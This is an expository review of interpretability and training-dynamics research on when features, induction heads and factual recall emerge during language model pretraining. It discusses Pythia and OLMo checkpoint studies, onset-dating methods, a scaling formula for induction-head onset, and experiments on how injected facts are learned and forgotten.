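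The curves need careful interpretation. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares models before and after fine-tuning, points out that standard crosscoder training doesn't force any feature to belong to only one model, so researchers apply labels such as "specific to this checkpoint" afterwards, based on relative decoder norms. Features also exist before any training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained models. But the features from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens and didn't become more abstract in later layers. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that training created a feature, and a curve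 used to date a feature should include step 0.

### What four dictionary studies found

Besides Ge and colleagues and He and colleagues, two other groups have followed features through training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used small crosscoders on a few selected checkpoints. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders and matched features that were active on the same tokens.

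| Study | Models | Checkpoints | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, BLOOM-1B | Two or three at a time, from four per model | Crosscoder on the middle layer, 16,384 features |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Pythia-6.9B | 32, including all 20 before step 10,000 | Crosscoder, mainly on the middle layer, up to 98,304 features |
| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M | Seven: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 | One autoencoder per checkpoint at each of four layers |
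| He and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, OLMo-2-7B | 32 | Crosscoder on the rows of the readout |

Ge and colleagues found two main kinds of feature. One kind was present at step 0, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. The other began to form around step 1,000. Some features grew gradually and others abruptly. Features that Claude Sonnet 4 rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features.

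They also report that most features, once formed, lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. That is different from 60% of training, because the snapshots are concentrated at the start. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present in 21 of the 32 snapshots, or 66%. The turning point at step 1,000 is also imprecise, because the neighbouring snapshots are at steps 512 and 2,000 and the change could have happened anywhere in between.

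Bayazit and colleagues first looked for checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests jumped or the vectors changed a lot. For Pythia-1B they chose those at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. (These labels seem to assume 2 million tokens per step, which would make them steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000.) They then estimated how much disabling each feature would hurt the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect verb, and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

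RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

where IE_c is the estimated effect at checkpoint c. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered almost only at the end. A feature for the word fragment "man" had 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. It may have stopped mattering for most of training, or it may have dipped briefly around 4 billion tokens, and three checkpoints can't settle which.

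Overall, detectors for particular word fragments gave way to detectors for broader grammatical categories, and this shift continued after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages partly merged into shared ones. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose, and that their gradient-based estimates don't strictly guarantee causation.

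Stecher and colleagues focused on features that stayed stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They call these features carriers, and found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. By step 1,000, 73% of the carriers in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were present. Their activity patterns already resembled the final ones, but their directions were close to random, which fits the rotation that Ge and colleagues found.

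The definition somewhat favours early features, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 can't be in four of the checkpoints. The long gaps between checkpoints also affect the estimate that features appeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training. For example, a feature that forms at step 50,000 and disappears by step 70,000 is in none of the seven checkpoints.

The evidence that carriers matter more than similar features is better for Pythia-410M than for Pythia-160M. Removing all the carriers from Pythia-410M raised the loss by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.14 for a matched group of less persistent features. In Pythia-160M the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping confidence intervals. Nearly all the effect in Pythia-160M came from 19 carriers without a clear interpretation, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters. Removing the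 other 32, which have more sensible labels, had almost no effect. Stecher and colleagues call their evidence correlational and say it doesn't establish how the carriers form.

He et al. applied their crosscoder to the weights of the readout, so they needed no text to fit it. In all three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600. Over roughly the same period in Pythia-160M, the readout's rows came to group words into categories such as animals. By step 1,000, a probe could recognize all 35 categories they tested. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, a similar fraction of the way through training, but it wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

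A result can depend heavily on which checkpoints are used to train the dictionary. In He and colleagues' main Pythia-1B crosscoder, 24% of the readout's features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%.

These studies all found that a lot changes in Pythia around the first 1% of training. They aren't independent confirmations, because they use the same family of models, trained on the same data with a learning-rate warm-up that ends at step 1,430.

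### From a curve to an onset

Suppose that an attention head in a Pythia model has the following prefix-matching scores (the numbers are made up):

| Step | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

**A threshold** is the simplest rule. The score passes 0.3 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 0.5 between steps 2,000 and 3,000. Drawing straight lines between the points puts the onsets at about steps 1,625 and 2,143. Noise can push a score over the threshold too early. On a test with 320 two-choice questions, a model that guesses will typically score about 3 percentage points above or below 50%. To guard against this when dating the word categories, He and colleagues counted a category only after the probe's accuracy had stayed above 55%, and at least 5 points above its level at step 0, for three checkpoints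 in a row.

**The steepest rise** needs no threshold, and Olsson and colleagues used the slope of the in-context learning score to mark out their period of rapid change. But the date depends on whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic. Per step, the made-up score rises fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000, by 0.40 compared with 0.35 over the next thousand. On a logarithmic axis, which many researchers use, the slope is the rise per doubling of the step number. Going from 2,000 to 3,000 is only 0.58 of a doubling, so the score rises by 0.60 per doubling there, compared with 0.40 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the later interval is steeper.

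A **change point** is the split that best divides the curve into two parts, each with its own average. The program tries every split and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from the averages. For the scores above, splitting between steps 1,000 and 2,000 gives a total of 0.115, and splitting between 2,000 and 3,000 gives 0.117, so the two fit almost equally well. The method also returns a date for a curve that rises in a straight line and has no change point, so researchers can check whether two levels fit much better than a line. For the readout, He and colleagues instead combined six measures of change, then shifted each measure in time at random to see how often such a strong coincidence would arise by chance.

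The choice of metric can also make gradual growth look sudden. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the success rate goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. A plot of this rate looks flat for a long time and then climbs steeply, even though p rose steadily.

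Factual recall has the same problem even when the answer is one token. If the probability of "Paris" climbs steadily from 10% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 20%, the top answer switches suddenly. Plotting the probability or the loss avoids this, but as He and colleagues point out, those measurements also depend on the readout and may still show an ability later than it forms.

### The limit set by checkpoint spacing

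The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely any rule can date an event. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their own models between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In Pythia, that range corresponds to steps 1,192 to 2,384, and the nearest checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. A head that formed over this range would be absent at the first checkpoint, about two-thirds of the way through its formation at the second and complete at the third. Judging whether it formed smoothly or in a jump would depend on the single measurement at step 2,000.

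When checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, two heads that form 800 steps apart can receive the same date, so coinciding dates are weaker evidence that two changes are related. Olsson and colleagues make this point about their large models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 evenly spaced ones for each small model.

Replaying this part of training gives a more precise date. Pythia-1B has published optimizer states for every checkpoint, so a researcher could resume training at step 1,000, feed in batches 1,000 to 2,999 as recorded, and save the weights every 50 steps. This takes 1.4% of the full run's computation and yields 40 checkpoints, 24 of them within the period of formation. If the score passes the threshold between steps 1,750 and 1,800, a researcher who also saved the optimizer state at step 1,750 can replay from there, save the weights at every step, and narrow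 the interval to one batch.

If the replay's scores at steps 2,000 and 3,000 differ noticeably from those of the published checkpoints, the date applies to the replay and may not apply to the original run.

Dating a structure much more finely than the time it takes to form is of little use. A head that develops over 1,200 steps may pass a threshold of 0.5 on a single update, and the text in that batch can be looked up. But if that update only raised the score from 0.499 to 0.501, almost all of the growth up to that point came from earlier batches, and a threshold of 0.4 would have been crossed on a different batch.

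## When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues first dated induction heads in 2022, by following 34 models of 1 to 40 layers through training. In every model with more than one layer, the heads appeared early and within a short window. The team put this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in general, and at about 1 to 3 billion for their small models of up to six layers. For the large models, the window came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training.

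In the same window, the in-context learning score made more than three quarters of its total improvement and reached its final level. Loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but here it briefly fell faster again, making a bump in the loss curve that appeared nowhere else in training. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, had neither the bump nor the jump in the in-context learning score.

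The predictions for individual tokens changed as a copying mechanism would change them. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The models got much better at finishing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

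These changes are very unlikely to have coincided in so many models by chance, but they could share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be when a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together, which would allow induction heads, and perhaps other useful mechanisms, to form. In that case, induction heads might account for only part of the improvement in in-context learning.

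The agreement between models is also weaker evidence about the training text than it looks, because Olsson and colleagues trained all the models on the same tokens in the same order, except in the experiments that varied the dataset. If some stretch of text caused induction heads to form, it would have done so in all of these models at about the same time. They also trained another set of small models on internet books alone, and the same change occurred. That makes it less likely that the heads depend on something peculiar to one dataset, though this is only one alternative dataset.

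### Changing the architecture moves the date

Olsson and colleagues also tried to move the date on purpose. An induction head normally needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, because the key at each position has to carry information about the token before it. They changed the architecture so that every head could get this information directly. The new key at position j is

k_j ← σ(a) · k_j + (1 − σ(a)) · k_{j−1}

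where a is a number that each head learns and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If σ(a) is 1, the head is an ordinary one. If it is 0.5, then in the text A B … A the key at B is half B's own key and half A's. The query at the second A can now match the position of B without any help from an earlier layer.

With these "smeared keys", a one-layer model went through the change, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than usual. In both cases, the improvement in in-context learning shifted with the formation of the heads. This is better evidence of a link than a coincidence in time, because the researchers changed one thing and both dates moved. It shows that the mechanism of an induction head is enough to produce the improvement in small models. Olsson and colleagues note that it doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the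 improvement in a model with 40 layers, where other mechanisms may form in the same window.

The experiment also gives some evidence about the role of particular batches, although that wasn't its purpose. The smeared-key and ordinary models had the same training procedure and data order. The two-layer smeared-key model formed its induction heads earlier, so it didn't need the batches that the ordinary model was training on when its own heads formed. The date therefore depends at least partly on how hard the mechanism is to assemble. Those later batches could still have helped the ordinary model build its previous-token head, which the smeared-key model didn't need.

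### Similar dates across the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues asked whether the date depends on a model's size. They found circuits in the smaller Pythia models and tested models of up to 12 billion weights on the same four tasks: choosing the right name in the sentence about John and Mary, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

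They followed four kinds of attention head that help with the names or the years:

- Induction heads help with both tasks.
- Successor heads promote the next item in a series and help with the years.
- Name-mover heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence.
- Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word that has already occurred, which in Pythia helps to rule out the wrong name.

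At each checkpoint, the researchers scored every head in the circuit for each of these behaviours, then added up the scores and scaled the totals to compare checkpoints. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to complete the years followed immediately. Successor heads appeared at around the same time. Name-mover heads appeared at 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the names task. Copy-suppression heads arrived in the same period but at more varied speeds.

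Larger models learned the task with the names faster only up to a point. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as fast as the 160-million model. Tigges and colleagues think a limit on how quickly the heads can form may also limit how quickly the models learn the task. They also point to the theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. All Pythia models train on the same text, so under this theory they should all learn a given skill at about the same time.

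"Similar token counts" is a loose description because Pythia has no checkpoints between 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. Heads that formed at 2.3 billion tokens in one model and at 4 billion in another would get the same date.

A more serious problem is that the Pythia sizes all use the same batch size, sequence length and data order. Models that form an induction head after the same number of tokens have therefore also had the same number of updates and have just been trained on the same batches. Any of these could explain why the dates agree.

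### Predicting onset from batch size and context length

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) separated the effect of the number of training tokens from that of the number of updates. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text, mostly using a two-layer model with 50 million weights. In some runs, they kept the context length (the number of tokens in each training sequence) at 1,024 and varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences. In others, they kept the batch size at 16 and varied the context length from 4 to 2,048.

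To date each run, they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitted three straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. The onset is the point where the first two lines meet, so it marks the beginning of the rise. They added models with 125 and 350 million weights and six Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion. (They considered Pythia the only public family with early enough checkpoints. The first OLMo checkpoint after the start of training comes at about 4 billion tokens, probably too late.)

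No induction heads formed at context lengths of 16 or less. For the remaining 35 models, the number of updates before onset was approximately

U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the batch size in sequences, C is the context length in tokens, and T is e^13.26, or about 574,000. Multiplying both sides by B · C, the number of tokens per update, gives the number of tokens before onset:

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

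For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, so B^0.37 is about 13.0 and C^0.62 is about 113. Dividing 574,000 by their product, about 1,469, gives an onset at about step 390, or 0.82 billion tokens at 2,097,152 tokens per step.

This is well before the 2 billion tokens that Tigges and colleagues report. However, they use the summed scores of a whole circuit to date when the heads appear, while the formula estimates when the score of the best single head starts to rise. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so both dates could be right. The agreement isn't an independent test of the formula, since Pythia models were among the 35 used to fit it.

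According to the formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before onset by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length reduces the updates by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%. So induction heads don't form after a fixed number of updates or tokens. Using more tokens per update reduces the number of updates needed, but less than proportionally.

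Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with two more seeds each. They give the average onsets as logarithms, apparently to base 10. The table shows these onsets in steps and compares them with the formula.

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted steps | Observed steps | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
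| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula gets the broad pattern right, but some of its predictions are far off. Increasing the context length from 1,024 to 2,048 brought the onset forward by only 11%, compared with a predicted 35%, and increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 brought it forward by 16%, compared with a predicted 40%. The gains seem to level off for large updates, as Aoyama and colleagues also suspect.

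### How far to trust the formula

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986, partly because both are a number of updates multiplied by the same B · C. This product varies so much between runs that even a poor prediction of the number of updates would produce a high correlation. Predicting updates for models left out of the fit is a better test of the formula. In five such tests, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

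Adding the number of weights to the formula didn't improve it. The estimated exponent for model size was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. This rules out a large effect of size but not a moderate one, since a model ten times larger could still form its heads up to 26% earlier or 33% later. Every model with more than 350 million weights was a Pythia model, so nobody has checked in this data whether batch size and context length have the same effect in large models as in small ones.

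The exponents also depend on how onset is measured. When Aoyama and colleagues dated onset by how often the model's top prediction on repeated text was correct, they got exponents of 0.59 and 0.80 instead of 0.37 and 0.62. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, that version of the formula puts onset at about step 9,200, roughly three times as late as the other version. A head can begin to attend to the right token long before the model's top prediction changes.

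The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained provide an outside test of the formula. Training used about a million tokens per step and a context length of 8,192, or about 128 sequences per batch. The formula predicts an onset at around step 360, or 0.4 billion tokens. The observed window began at about 1 billion tokens, at least two and a half times the prediction. It's hard to say what caused the gap, because the two groups used different definitions of the onset and different training set-ups, notably in the length of the learning-rate warm-up. The context length was also four times the longest used in the fit. The formula describes a particular range of training set-ups, so it would be unwise to rely on it for a modern model with much longer sequences.

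### How much repetition the text needs

The formula doesn't account for the text's content, but copying doesn't help a model predict text without repetition. Aoyama and colleagues studied the effect of repetition separately, first by selecting sequences of web text so that a chosen share contained a repeated pair of tokens. When only 30% did, no induction heads formed. Above 30%, the score rose more steeply and ended higher as the share increased.

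They found that repetition had no statistically significant effect on the date of onset, and concluded that it changes how fast the rise happens but not when it starts. I think this conclusion goes further than the evidence supports.

Onset tended to come earlier with more repetition (correlation −0.64). The correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but with so few runs, even a correlation of that size can fail to reach significance.

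For a finer test, they defined two quantities. **Frequency** is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already occurred in it. **Reliability** is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token also followed an earlier copy. In "the cat sat because the cat ran", two of the seven words are repeats, so the frequency is 2/7. The second "the" is followed by "cat" again, but the second "cat" is followed by "ran" instead of "sat", so the reliability is 1/2.

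Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the pair statistics of real web text, setting the two quantities in the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities, and checked whether induction heads had formed by the end. The boundary between success and failure was close to

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

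Along this line, the fitted model predicts a best prefix-matching score of 0.5. At a frequency of 0.1, the text must have a reliability of about 0.37, and at a frequency of 0.5, about 0.20. Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency. A language model can apparently learn to copy from rare opportunities if copying usually works, but gains little from frequent ones if copying usually fails.

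The boundary doesn't apply directly to real text. In 1,024-token sequences of the web text used for the main experiments, the average frequency is 0.46 and the average reliability is 0.14. At that frequency, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.21, so induction heads shouldn't form, but they do. One likely reason is that the artificial text spreads its repetition evenly, while real text concentrates it in names, set phrases and lists. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether spreading repetition evenly is a sensible way to imitate language.

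They also generated text from entirely artificial rules. When the text had very little repetition, no induction heads formed under any rule. When it had a lot, induction heads formed whenever each token affected the next one. Near the boundary between these two levels of repetition, induction heads formed only if the tokens also fell into categories and had a word-like distribution, with a few very common tokens and many rare ones. These results use the prefix-matching score. Other measurements showed some copying even when the underlying rule made each token independent of the one before it.

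### A model small enough for a proof

Muşat and colleagues studied a case simple enough that they could prove what happens. The model receives N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors, so the model can't memorize the answers. It has two attention layers with one head each, and no MLPs.

This model has 114,688 weights if each vector has 64 numbers, but Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves them in only 19 independent ways. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that rotating all the items, or all the labels, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The average gradient must then have the same symmetry, so each block of the weight matrices is zero, a fixed matrix multiplied by an adjustable number, or a sum of two such terms. The 19 adjustable numbers are the pseudo-parameters.

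In experiments, only the three parameters that make up an induction head grew large. When the researchers trained these three and held the other 16 at zero, the head formed in much the same way but slightly sooner.

The three emerge in the reverse of the order in which the finished model uses them:

1. The output weight comes first. Untrained attention averages over everything in the context, and this average contains a little of the correct label, so copying it to the output already helps.
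2. The matching weight comes second. The untrained first layer also averages, which gives each label a faint trace of its item, and the second layer can start to match on that trace.
3. The weight for attending to the preceding item comes last. By now the rest of the mechanism is in place, so its gradient is strong and it grows quickly.

As the number of pairs N grows, the signal for the first step shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the signal for the second in proportion to 1/N². The total training time to onset therefore grows with the square of N, so for long contexts, doubling N makes it about four times as long.

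This seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found that induction heads form earlier when contexts are longer. But in the artificial task a longer context only adds wrong answers to choose from, while in ordinary text it also gives more predictions per update and more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits level off at long contexts and the difficulty of finding the right token then matters more, but they call this only a plausible account.

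A small model can show that a mechanism is possible, or that something thought to be required for it isn't. But it is a poor guide to when the mechanism forms in a large model, which has other ways to reduce its loss. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found that transformers trained on artificial sequences first predicted from how often each token had occurred in the context, then later switched suddenly to using pairs of consecutive tokens. The availability of the simpler solution seems to have delayed the better one. Natural text offers many more simple solutions than these sequences do.

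In their proof, Muşat and colleagues assume that every update uses the gradient averaged over the entire data distribution, so every step uses the same data. An induction head still forms after a long wait, so a sudden onset doesn't require a special batch.

### What the dates imply about particular batches

The experiments on batch size also indicate that, if the text contains enough reliable repetition, onset depends on the size and number of updates rather than on a particular passage. At a context length of 1,024, the formula puts onset at about 19 million tokens for a batch size of 4 and about 407 million for a batch size of 512. All of these runs used the same billion-token sample, so if one passage were responsible, changing the batch size shouldn't move onset so far through the data.

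Individual batches could still affect when induction heads form. The onset typically varied by 2% to 16% between seeds, depending on the setting. If the onset in a Pythia model varied by 7%, it would move by about 27 steps, or 57 million tokens. An unusually repetitive run of batches might bring the onset forward by that much, but so might favorable starting weights, and three seeds per setting aren't enough to distinguish the two.

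Reading the batches just before onset won't explain its timing either. In 2,048-token sequences from the Pile, tokenized with GPT-2's tokenizer, an average of 72% of tokens have already occurred in the sequence, and 56% of those complete a repeated pair. A researcher who reads the Pythia batches around step 390 will find plenty of text where copying helps prediction, but would find about as much at step 39,000.

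## When facts become recallable

Once a model has working induction heads, it can copy almost any repeated pattern, so it makes sense to give their formation a single date. Factual recall has no single date, because a model may be able to recall the capital of France long before it can recall who directed a minor film. Models also learn facts from particular texts, such as sequences that mention both France and Paris, and researchers with a complete record of the training data can count those texts.

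The date when a model learns a fact also depends on what counts as knowing it. Here, a fact is "stored" once training has changed the weights in a way that some test can detect. It is "retrievable" once an ordinary question makes the right answer one of the model's top candidates, and "ranked first" once that answer is the top candidate. Accuracy measures only whether the fact is ranked first, which may happen long after it is stored.

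### Adding invented facts to the training data

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) controlled when a model read about a fact to study how the model learned it. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented things, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They then resumed training of the Allen Institute's first OLMo models from three checkpoints, at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, with the optimizer state restored. They used OLMo's recorded batches, but added an invented passage to the start of some sequences and cut the same number of tokens from the end.

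Forty passages appeared ten times in identical form, once every 100 steps. Another forty appeared ten times but were worded differently each time, and the last forty appeared once. Each passage had 15 test sentences: five copied from it, five paraphrased, and five that required combining information from several sentences in the passage. After every step, the researchers measured the log probability of the phrase that completes each test sentence.

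The log probability jumped after each exposure and then fell. It took several steps to peak because Adam's running average keeps applying part of an old gradient, so the researchers looked for the peak within 50 steps. The jump was largest for copied sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for sentences that combined information. Repeated exposure to identical text produced bigger jumps than exposure to reworded versions on all three kinds of sentence, but those gains faded faster, and the two groups were at similar levels by step 2,000.

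This is much stronger evidence about particular batches than anything available for induction heads, because the model could not have read about the Zorgon-Calidus government anywhere else and the jumps came when the researchers inserted the passages.

The average jump was about the same size at all three checkpoints, though it was larger in the 7-billion-weight model than in the 1-billion-weight model. A model that has read 1.5 trillion tokens therefore doesn't seem to learn more from one exposure than a model that has read 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that models with more training know more facts mainly because they have seen more facts, more often. They didn't test the earliest part of training, and the earliest checkpoint they tested of the 1-billion-weight model behaved erratically, so a model may need a minimum amount of training before it learns facts this steadily.

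### How quickly the gain fades

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the total gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (log probability at t − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the peak − log probability before the first exposure)

R fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

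The logarithm appears to be base 10, so a decay constant a of 0.25 means the model loses a quarter of the original gain each time t grows tenfold. For example, it loses a quarter between steps 10 and 100, and the same amount again between steps 100 and 1,000.

The table gives the decay constants for the 7-billion model on copied sentences, after ten identical exposures.

| Checkpoint | Learning rate at the start | Decay constant, original schedule | Decay constant, same learning rate for all |
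|---|---|---|---|
| Early (177 billion tokens) | 0.000280 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Middle (500 billion) | 0.000237 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Late (1.5 trillion) | 0.000101 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Under the original schedule, the late checkpoint forgot more slowly because of the optimization phase, not the model's maturity. Its learning rate was less than half as high, so each later update changed the weights less. When Chang and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same constant rate, the advantage disappeared. These runs also used batches one-sixteenth the size, so the values in the last column are best compared with each other.

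Extending the fitted line to zero gives an estimate of when the whole gain would be gone. For the middle checkpoint, this is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, after the last exposure. Chang and colleagues propose that a model cannot learn a fact whose appearances in the training data are farther apart than some such interval, which they call a learnability threshold, however long training continues. They followed the model for only about 1,600 steps after the last exposure, so the estimate is an extrapolation to about 15 times the longest interval they observed.

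With batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, the estimated time the gain would last dropped 37-fold when measured in text, to 2.8 billion tokens. Smaller batches fit more updates into the same amount of text, so the drop measured in updates was much smaller, from about 25,000 steps to 11,000. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the number of weight updates than on the amount of training text.

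### When repetition outpaces forgetting

A simplified example shows why the spacing of exposures could matter so much. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and a wrong answer 10%. Each exposure adds 0.3 to the log probability of the right answer, multiplying its probability by 1.35. Half of this gain remains after 100 steps, a quarter after 1,000 and none after 10,000, for a decay constant of 0.25. The gains from different exposures fade independently and add up.

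If the model meets the fact every 100 steps, the gain left just before each new exposure eventually settles at

0.3 × Σ (0.5 − 0.25 · log₁₀ k), summed over k from 1 to 100 ≈ 3.15

where k = 1 is the most recent exposure. This multiplies the starting probability by about 23. The same calculation for longer intervals gives:

| Interval between exposures | Probability just before an exposure | Probability just after |
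|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 23% | 32% |
| 1,000 steps | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 steps | 1.0% | 1.3% |

At an interval of 10,000 steps, the model starts again from 1% each time, and a longer run wouldn't help.

When the fact appears every 100 steps, the right answer first passes the wrong one just after the 30th exposure, but falls behind again before the 31st. It stays ahead only from the 37th exposure on. A researcher with a checkpoint at every step could therefore defend any date in a range of 700 steps. Someone who looked up the batch just before the switch would find a text that states the fact. That text did help, but no more than each earlier exposure, and the earlier exposures produced most of the remaining gain.

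Learning real facts is more complicated. Chang and colleagues measured how the combined gain from ten exposures faded, which doesn't show that the gain from each exposure fades independently. The probability of the wrong answer also changes as the model trains on other text.

### A plateau before the first facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the start of fact learning, which Chang and colleagues had left out. They trained small models, with 44 million weights in the default version, on computer-generated biographies of invented people. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. The test biographies described the same people in sentences the model hadn't seen, so memorizing the wording wouldn't help.

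At first, the model learned how common each attribute value was. If 16 birthplaces were equally common, a model that had learned only this would have a loss of ln 16, or about 2.77, on a one-token birthplace. The loss stayed at this level for a long time before the model began to learn facts about individuals. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people, which fits the idea that the model needs several examples about the same person before it can learn that attributes belong to individuals.

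Accuracy was close to zero throughout the plateau, but the model's attention was changing. To show that this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues saved attention patterns from various points in one run and substituted them for those of a new model trained from scratch. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau. With patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, it learned more slowly than with untrained patterns, apparently because the early model attended to words indicating the type of attribute and neglected the name.

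The proposed explanation for the plateau is based on how errors travel back through the network. When the model gets a birthplace wrong, the correction must reach the weights that process the person's name. If attention doesn't yet connect the birthplace to the name, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words. A sentence that states a fact may therefore have little lasting effect before the connection forms and a much larger effect afterwards, so the text in a batch isn't enough to predict what the model will learn from it.

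These models were trained without learning-rate warm-up, so the end of warm-up can't explain the plateau. The plateau also appeared at different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes. Making some people appear much more often than others shortened it, up to a point. The people who appear often seem to help the model build the connections, which it can then use for rare ones. Natural text also mentions some people far more than others, so the plateau may be short in a real language model, and it had presumably ended long before 170 billion tokens, where Chang and colleagues began.

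### Counting how often the text states a fact

Researchers usually count a mention of a fact whenever its subject and object appear in the same text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did this for about 10,000 terms in the recorded training sequences of OLMo. They counted pairs within sequences rather than whole documents because the model never processes the two halves of a split document together. Searching about 2 trillion tokens took 900 processors roughly a day.

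They compared these counts with a particular sign that a model has organized a relation, such as "capital of", in a simple way. If s is the vector for a subject in a middle layer and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the object, the relation is linear when

o ≈ W · s + b

with the same matrix W and vector b for every subject. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples. To test the result, they used it to edit a subject's vector so that the model would, for example, say that Miles Davis played the guitar. The share of edits that work is called the causality score.

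The score rose with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects occurred together (correlation 0.82). It generally exceeded 0.9 once that average passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. This held at both early and late checkpoints, so the count can be used to predict when a relation will reach that score. A relation whose pairs occur together 50,000 times on average in 2 trillion tokens should pass OLMo-7B's threshold of 1,000 after about 40 billion tokens, while one that averages 2,000 should take about a trillion.

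This is hard to reconcile with rapid forgetting. If gains faded as in the worked example, a thousand mentions within 40 billion tokens should have a larger effect than a thousand spread over a trillion. Merullo and colleagues found no such difference, although eight checkpoints and 24 relations may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports contrary evidence. The models in its experiments were trained on artificial biographies mixed with web text. Accuracy on the biographies rose sharply once their share of the mixture passed a threshold. Below that threshold, longer training barely helped, even though it increased the total number of exposures. Forgetting between exposures would produce this result, but a small model might also fail to learn rare facts because its limited capacity is better used on other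 text.

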